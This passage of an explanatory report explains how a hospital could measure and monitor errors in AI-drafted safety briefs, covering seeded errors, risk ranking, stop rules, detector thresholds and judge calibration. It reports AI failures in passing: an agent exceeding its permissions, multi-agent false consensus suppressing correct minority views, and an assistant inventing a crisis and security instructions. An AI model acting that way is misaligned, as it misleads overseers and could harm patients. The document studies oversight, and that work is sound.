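3. **Record the reason for accepting each claim.** "Reports 2-0412 and 2-0419 both give a time after 10 pm" is a reason that somebody else can check. "Consistent with the data" is not. Stein warns that a record which merely repeats the AI system's reasoning keeps the form of a review without its function.
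4. **Insert seeded errors.** A colleague adds known errors to some of the briefs and keeps a list of them. The deputy knows that this happens, but not when or where. The colleague removes any remaining seeded errors before a brief goes to the director.

The reviewers also need a written definition of an error before the test begins. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues had AI models judge possible errors in clinical notes, and changing only the instructions moved the share that the models confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Human reviewers may be less sensitive to wording, but if two nurses have different ideas of what counts as an error, their figures still won't be comparable.

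Seeded errors should be plausible, and a language model can help write them. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers instructed Gemini 3 Flash to give wrong but believable answers about videos. The hospital could ask a model for ten believable misreadings of the Ward 3 reports and have a nurse confirm that each is wrong.

### Estimating how many errors remain

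The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch measures their recall, which can be used to estimate how many real errors they missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some fish, returning them to the water, and later checking what share of the marked ones turns up in a new catch.

Suppose the hospital spreads 40 seeded errors over ten old briefs, four in each. The reviewers find 30 of them, along with 12 real errors that nobody had known about. The estimated number of real errors is

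N = r × S / s = 12 × 40 / 30 = 16

where r is the number of real errors found, S the number of seeded errors and s the number of seeded errors found. The reviewers found 75% of the seeded errors. If they also found 75% of the real ones, the 12 they found are three quarters of 16, so they missed four.

Someone has to check the 12 flagged errors against the source first. If three are false alarms, the estimate drops to 12 real errors, including three that the reviewers missed.

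Chance also affects the result. Finding 30 of 40 is compatible with a true recall of about 60% to 86%, which would mean there were 14 to 20 real errors, of which reviewers missed two to eight. The true uncertainty is larger, because chance also affected which real errors the reviewers found.

The estimate rests on the assumption that seeded and real errors are equally hard to spot. The discharge-summary trial gives good reason to doubt this, since doctors caught additions three times as often as wrong abbreviations. Suppose 30 of the hospital's seeded errors were fabrications and ten were misreadings. The totals are the same as before, but the hospital now makes a separate estimate for each kind:

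| | Seeded | Seeded and found | Recall | Real and found | Estimated real | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 30 | 27 | 90% | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Misreadings | 10 | 3 | 30% | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | | 12 | 20 | 8 |

The reviewers now appear to have missed eight errors instead of four. The first estimate was too low because fabrications, which are easy to spot, made up three quarters of the seeded errors but only half of the real ones. The new estimate is imprecise because it relies on only ten seeded misreadings. Reviewers found three of them, which is compatible with a recall of 11% to 60%, so there could be between 5 and 28 real misreadings. The hospital should use more seeded errors of the kinds reviewers find hard.

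Sorting errors by kind doesn't fully solve the problem, because errors of the same kind also vary. A colleague who invents misreadings tends to think of noticeable ones, such as a swapped ward number, while the assistant's real ones may be subtler. Reviewers may also be more alert during a test, especially if they keep finding errors. Both effects make reviewers look better than they are, so it is safer to treat the estimate of missed errors as a minimum.

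Reviewers can't find some errors by comparing the brief with the assistant's source. For example, the deputy wouldn't notice the 29 reports missing from Ward 6, because the brief matches the folder. If the colleague seeds errors by removing reports from the folder, the reviewers will probably find neither the seeded errors nor the real ones. The formula then gives 0 × S / 0, which is undefined. The hospital will have learned that its review doesn't catch missing reports, but not how many are missing.

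## Measuring errors in a system in use

A hospital doesn't have time to run every test on every claim each quarter, so it has to decide which errors matter most, how many claims to check, and which findings should keep a brief from reaching the director. It also has to know how much to trust the results, because the number of errors a detector flags can be far from the true number. The hospital's figures are again invented.

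### Ranking the possible errors

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to plan checks before anything goes wrong. A team lists the steps of a process. For each step, they write down how it could fail, why, what the effect would be, and what would reveal the failure. The team then ranks the failures and decides which need better checks.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts the method to AI. It covers failures in the technical components, in an agent's cycle of planning and acting, in the agent's conduct (such as exceeding its permissions), and in the network of agents and people around it. A table lists 12 types of failure with their typical causes, warning signs and controls. For unsupported content, the warning signs are missing citations and contradictions with the source, and the controls include checking where each statement came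 from.

The hospital would have to add to this table. It covers omitted facts only where agents pass information to one another, and it has no row for a system that optimises the wrong measure. It also doesn't rank the failures.

Traditional FMEA ranks them by multiplying three scores. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* uses the common version, which scores severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. The product, called the risk priority number, runs from 1 to 1,000. The hospital's scores might look like this:

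| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brief leaves out an equipment fault | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| A ward's reports never reach the assistant | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
| The brief rounds percentages inconsistently | 2 | 9 | 9 | 162 |
| The brief invents a cause | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |

By this measure, inconsistent rounding is as urgent as losing a ward's reports and more urgent than inventing a cause. This ranking is unreliable because the scores are ordinal, as Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. They put failures in order but don't measure the distance between them. If an occurrence score of 2 stands for one brief in 100 and a score of 4 for one in ten, the score doubles while the frequency rises tenfold. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), on IT security, shows that two scenarios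 whose scores have the same product can differ in real risk by a factor of almost 1,000.

Broad categories can mislead even without multiplication. In an example that Krisper takes from earlier work, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. A military risk table could still rate the first as medium and the second as high.

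Krisper also objects that making a failure easier to detect lowers the score but not the hazard. The objection is less convincing for a brief, because an error that somebody corrects before the director reads it does no harm. But easier detection would lower the score even if nobody acted on the alerts.

It is safer to sort failures by severity first and then use real frequencies wherever the hospital has them. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns proton therapy, assesses the treatment process as if there were no checks, then again with each check. The hospital can use the same method to choose between its own checks. It would show that comparing the folder with the register helps greatly with missing reports but not with invented causes.

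### Grading severity

Severity grades need a written definition. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) call an error in a clinical note major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They tested GPT-4 on transcripts of mock consultations, in 18 experiments with 25 notes each. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

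| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, although they stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. A hospital that concentrated on hallucinations would therefore miss most of the serious errors.

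The framework then combines the likelihood of an error with the harm it could do. Harm has five levels and depends partly on the number of patients, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". A hospital could adopt these levels even though the error rates come from an old model.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from prompts in the company's product. They conclude that their best versions made fewer errors than human note-takers, but the human figures come from a different study. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's.

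Few studies grade harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

### Deciding what stops the system

The hospital should decide in advance what it will do about each kind of error, since it will be tempted to excuse one when the brief is already late. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, attach a fixed response to each of four severity levels. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing, and a critical one requires human review before anyone relies on the result. Marginal failures get periodic sampling, and software handles negligible ones. The hospital's version could be:

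| Possible error | Check | When | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ward's reports are missing | Compare the folder with the register | Before the assistant runs | Stop until the reports are there |
| A rate is wrong | Recalculate it from the tables | Every brief | Hold the brief |
| An equipment fault is left out | Use the nurse's checklist | Every brief | Hold the brief |
| A cause is invented | Have a judge check the claims and a person read its flags | Every brief | Remove the claim, and hold the brief if the ranking depends on it |
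| The ranking rewards fewer reports instead of fewer injuries | Compare it with X-ray and surgery records | Every year | Switch off the ranking |
| A date is wrong but doesn't affect the decision | Check a random sample | Every quarter | Correct and log it |

The check for missing reports comes first because a large fault can hide smaller ones. Boston and colleagues ran an unfinished auditing system 220 times on artificial company documents, inserting an error in 100 of the runs. Their monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the severity rules sent only 243 of them to human reviewers. But the runs with inserted errors looked the same as the clean runs, because the system was reading every document as an invoice. A counting fault in the test software caused 220 of those 243 findings. The rules greatly reduced the reviewers' work but didn't help them find the inserted errors. Four of the five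 authors work for Reins AI.

Several small errors may also justify stopping. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a monthly error budget in which a critical failure counts three times and a high-severity one twice. In its invented example, a credit assistant with one failure of each kind gets a warning, but a chatbot with two high-severity failures doesn't, because it handles five times as many requests and does less risky work. These weights have the same problem as ordinal scores, since two high-severity failures count for more than one critical failure. The hospital could keep a budget for lesser errors and respond to each critical error separately.

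### Setting thresholds when errors are rare

Most of a good detector's flags can be false alarms. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. With 90% recall, it flags 18 of the 20. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also flags 49 of the 980 true claims. Only 18 of the 67 flagged claims are false, so the precision is about 27%. In general,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate, here 2%. Changing one number at a time shows which matters most:

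| Change | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| False-positive rate falls to 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| Only five of the 1,000 claims are false | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8% |

The last row means that if the assistant improves, a larger share of the detector's flags will be wrong. Reviewers may then stop taking the flags seriously, even though the detector works as well as before.

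The threshold should depend on how much harm a missed error would do. Suppose checking a claim takes five minutes. If an error in the ranking would waste ten hours of staff time, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 5/600, or 0.8%. If a wrong date would take 20 minutes to sort out later, the chance has to exceed 25%. This calculation works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about one in ten claims with a score of 10% is wrong. It also doesn't work well for harm to patients, which is hard to express in minutes, so a person should check every claim that could cause serious harm.

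### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second detector could remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would also flag about 16 of the 18 false claims and two or three of the 49 true ones, so the precision for claims flagged by both would be 87%. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would flag all 67, and precision would stay at 27%.

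Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, show how little agreement between models can mean. They studied six systems in which language models play different medical specialists, discuss a case and settle on an answer. An automated auditor followed 14,400 cases and looked for failures in the discussion:

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
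| Agents repeated their first views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| The final reasoning gave undue weight to an agent's role | 28.76% |
| Agents introduced an unsupported fact or visual detail | 16.63% |
| A wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view | 5.11% |

In one case, an agent picked the right answer but mistook the label on a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp, and later discussion amplified the mistake. More discussion didn't reliably help. Undue deference to roles rose from 35% at the first attempt to combine the agents' views to 69% at the third.

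The 98% figure overstates the problem, because repeating a correct view does no harm. These agents could also read one another's opinions, whereas two checkers can work separately. But separation isn't enough if both checkers use the same model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual error rates underestimates the chance that they all fail.

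The hospital can deliberately insert errors and measure how often two checkers miss the same ones. Suppose each checker misses 10 of 100 inserted errors. If their mistakes are independent, about one error should get past both. If eight get past both, the second checker finds only two errors that the first missed. A calculation or a search of the register is likely to add more than another language model would, because it fails for different reasons than a language model does.

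### How many outputs to check

A clean sample puts a limit on the error rate but doesn't show that it is zero. Suppose a nurse checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about 1%. A quick approximation for other sample sizes is 3/n. The limit assumes that the nurse notices every error. If the nurse catches only 75% of them, it rises to 1.3%.

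Small samples give much less precise estimates of error rates. One of Asgari and colleagues' best versions produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but up to 11% of its notes could still contain one. Their lowest likelihood category is "below 1%", and a test on 25 notes is too small to show that an error is that rare.

What the rate refers to also matters. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the probability of failure, the rate of errors and their expected severity as separate measures. A low error rate per claim can still mean errors in many briefs, as the earlier calculation for fabrications showed. That calculation assumed independent errors, but one missing folder can make ten claims wrong. Checking claims from many briefs therefore gives better evidence than checking the same number from one.

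Error counts need a denominator, such as the number of claims checked. If reviewers found three errors last quarter and six this quarter, they may have checked twice as many claims, so the assistant hasn't necessarily got worse. Pan and colleagues found that companies testing self-driving cars in California rank differently by total disengagements (exits from self-driving mode) than by disengagements per mile.

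Random samples usually miss rare, severe errors. If one claim in 5,000 contains an error that could seriously harm a patient, a sample of 300 has only a 6% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the nurse would need to check about 15,000 claims, but the hospital's four briefs a year contain only 160.

The hospital therefore has to look where such errors are likely. It can check every claim about a death or serious injury and every claim that decides the order of the top two wards. It can also deliberately create difficult conditions, which Pan and colleagues call accelerated testing. For example, it could run the assistant on data from 20 past quarters, removing one ward's reports from some and supplying outdated patient-days in others.

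The error rate in a targeted sample is not the overall rate. Suppose 5% of claims concern serious injuries, and the nurse finds errors in 8 of 100 of these and in 1 of 100 of the rest. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 4.5%, but weighting each group's rate by its share of all claims gives an estimated overall rate of 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.4%.

### Calibrating an LLM judge

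A judge can check far more claims than a nurse, but the share it flags isn't the error rate. In the earlier example, it flagged 6.7% of the claims when only 2% were false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a method from 1978. It starts from the judge's recall r and false-positive rate f, measured on human-labelled claims as described earlier. If the true error rate is θ, the judge should flag a share

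p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

of all claims. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

which is the formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also derives, in slightly different notation. With the numbers above, θ = (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct rate.

When errors are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate, f. The estimate would be 3.1% if f were 4% instead of 5%, and 0.8% if f were 6%. The hospital therefore needs many correct claims in its labelled set. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work, the set in this example would have about ten correct claims for every wrong one.

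Even then, the correction may not be worth the effort. With 200 labelled claims divided in this way, the estimate would be 2%, give or take about four percentage points. If the nurse instead checked 200 random claims and found four errors, the margin would be about two points. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, when 2% of claims are wrong, a judge has to be right more than 98% of the time on both correct and wrong claims to give a better estimate than human checking alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, did better than people alone, although one did on an easier benchmark. A hospital short of time should use the judge to find individual errors and have people check a random sample to estimate how common errors are.

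Lee and colleagues' correction still works if errors become more or less common, as long as the judge's error rates on correct and wrong claims stay the same. This condition fails if the kind of error changes, for example from obvious fabrications to subtle misreadings. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) handles such differences by dividing the outputs into groups, for example by the judge's confidence, and estimating the judge's error rates separately in each. It also restricts those rates to a plausible range based on the human labels. This can introduce a small bias, but it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, mostly when there were few labels.

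Choosing which claims to label by the judge's own verdict distorts its measured recall. Zhu and colleagues' auditor had a recall of 96.5% in a test on 200 instances it had flagged and 200 it hadn't. Medical experts found 48 false alarms among the flagged instances and six missed failures among the others. In ordinary use, unflagged cases are much more common. Suppose the auditor flags 50 of 1,000 cases and each group has the same error rate as in the test. It would find 38 real failures and miss about 28, a recall of 57%. The hospital should label a random sample, or weight the two groups by how common they are in use.

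### One system's record of failures

Samples and detectors miss some failures because nobody thought to check for them. Wu's study of a personal-assistant system, described earlier, records such failures in detail. In four incidents, including the invented crisis at Hugging Face, the system turned an error or a misunderstood input into plausible prose. In another of the four, the system saved an automatic alert in its chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings.

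Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the system's automated checks had achieved:

| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Could the existing checks have fully caught it in advance? | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Could they have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Do the checks added afterwards block at least half of such failures? | 13 of 15 (87%) |

In 12 of the 15 cases, the checks missed the failure because they did not cover that type of problem. Any fault the checks caught early never became an incident, so the 0% doesn't mean they were useless. The 87% is a judgement about what the new checks would block, not a count of repeats they have blocked.

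Automatic checks seem to help stop failures from recurring. Two days after Wu added a missing line of code in one place, the same omission turned up in eight others. No failure recurred once a program searched the whole system for it, although the study lasted only eight weeks. The checks also need testing. For months, 67 of them had run no code and reported success every time. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that the check still passed. The hospital can do the same by removing a ward's reports from a test folder and confirming that the assistant stops.

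The paper covers one system, and its only author also built and ran that system. The AI model Claude helped to build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper, and nobody independent classified the incidents. Another organisation therefore can't use the percentages to predict how well its own checks would do.

### Retesting after updates

Test results apply only to the version tested. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. Even a sensible change can increase errors. In Asgari and colleagues' tests, extracting the facts before writing, a design suggested earlier for the hospital's assistant, produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions over 25 notes. An experiment that used a structured prompt produced 4 and 24 over the same number of notes. The prompts also differed, so the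 extra step may not be the only cause, but the hospital should test this design with its own model before adopting it.

The hospital needs two sets of test cases. A fixed set contains old reports with known answers, including every report that led to a serious failure, and shows whether a past error has returned. A new set of recent reports can reveal errors nobody has seen before. Both versions of the assistant should process the same reports, so that differences between reports aren't mistaken for differences between versions.

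Small differences may still be due to chance. If the old version makes three errors in 300 claims and the new one makes nine, that is fairly weak evidence that the new version is worse. The hospital should look at the errors themselves and keep the old version if the new one makes a critical error that the old one didn't. It should not change the judge at the same time, because either the new version or the new judge could then explain a different error count. When the supplier updates the judge, the hospital has to measure the judge's recall and false-positive rate again.

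Suppliers may also change a model without telling customers. The hospital can detect this by running part of the fixed set before every brief, as long as it has recorded how much the answers normally vary between runs. If the answers vary more than usual, or an old error returns, the hospital should hold the brief and run the full tests.
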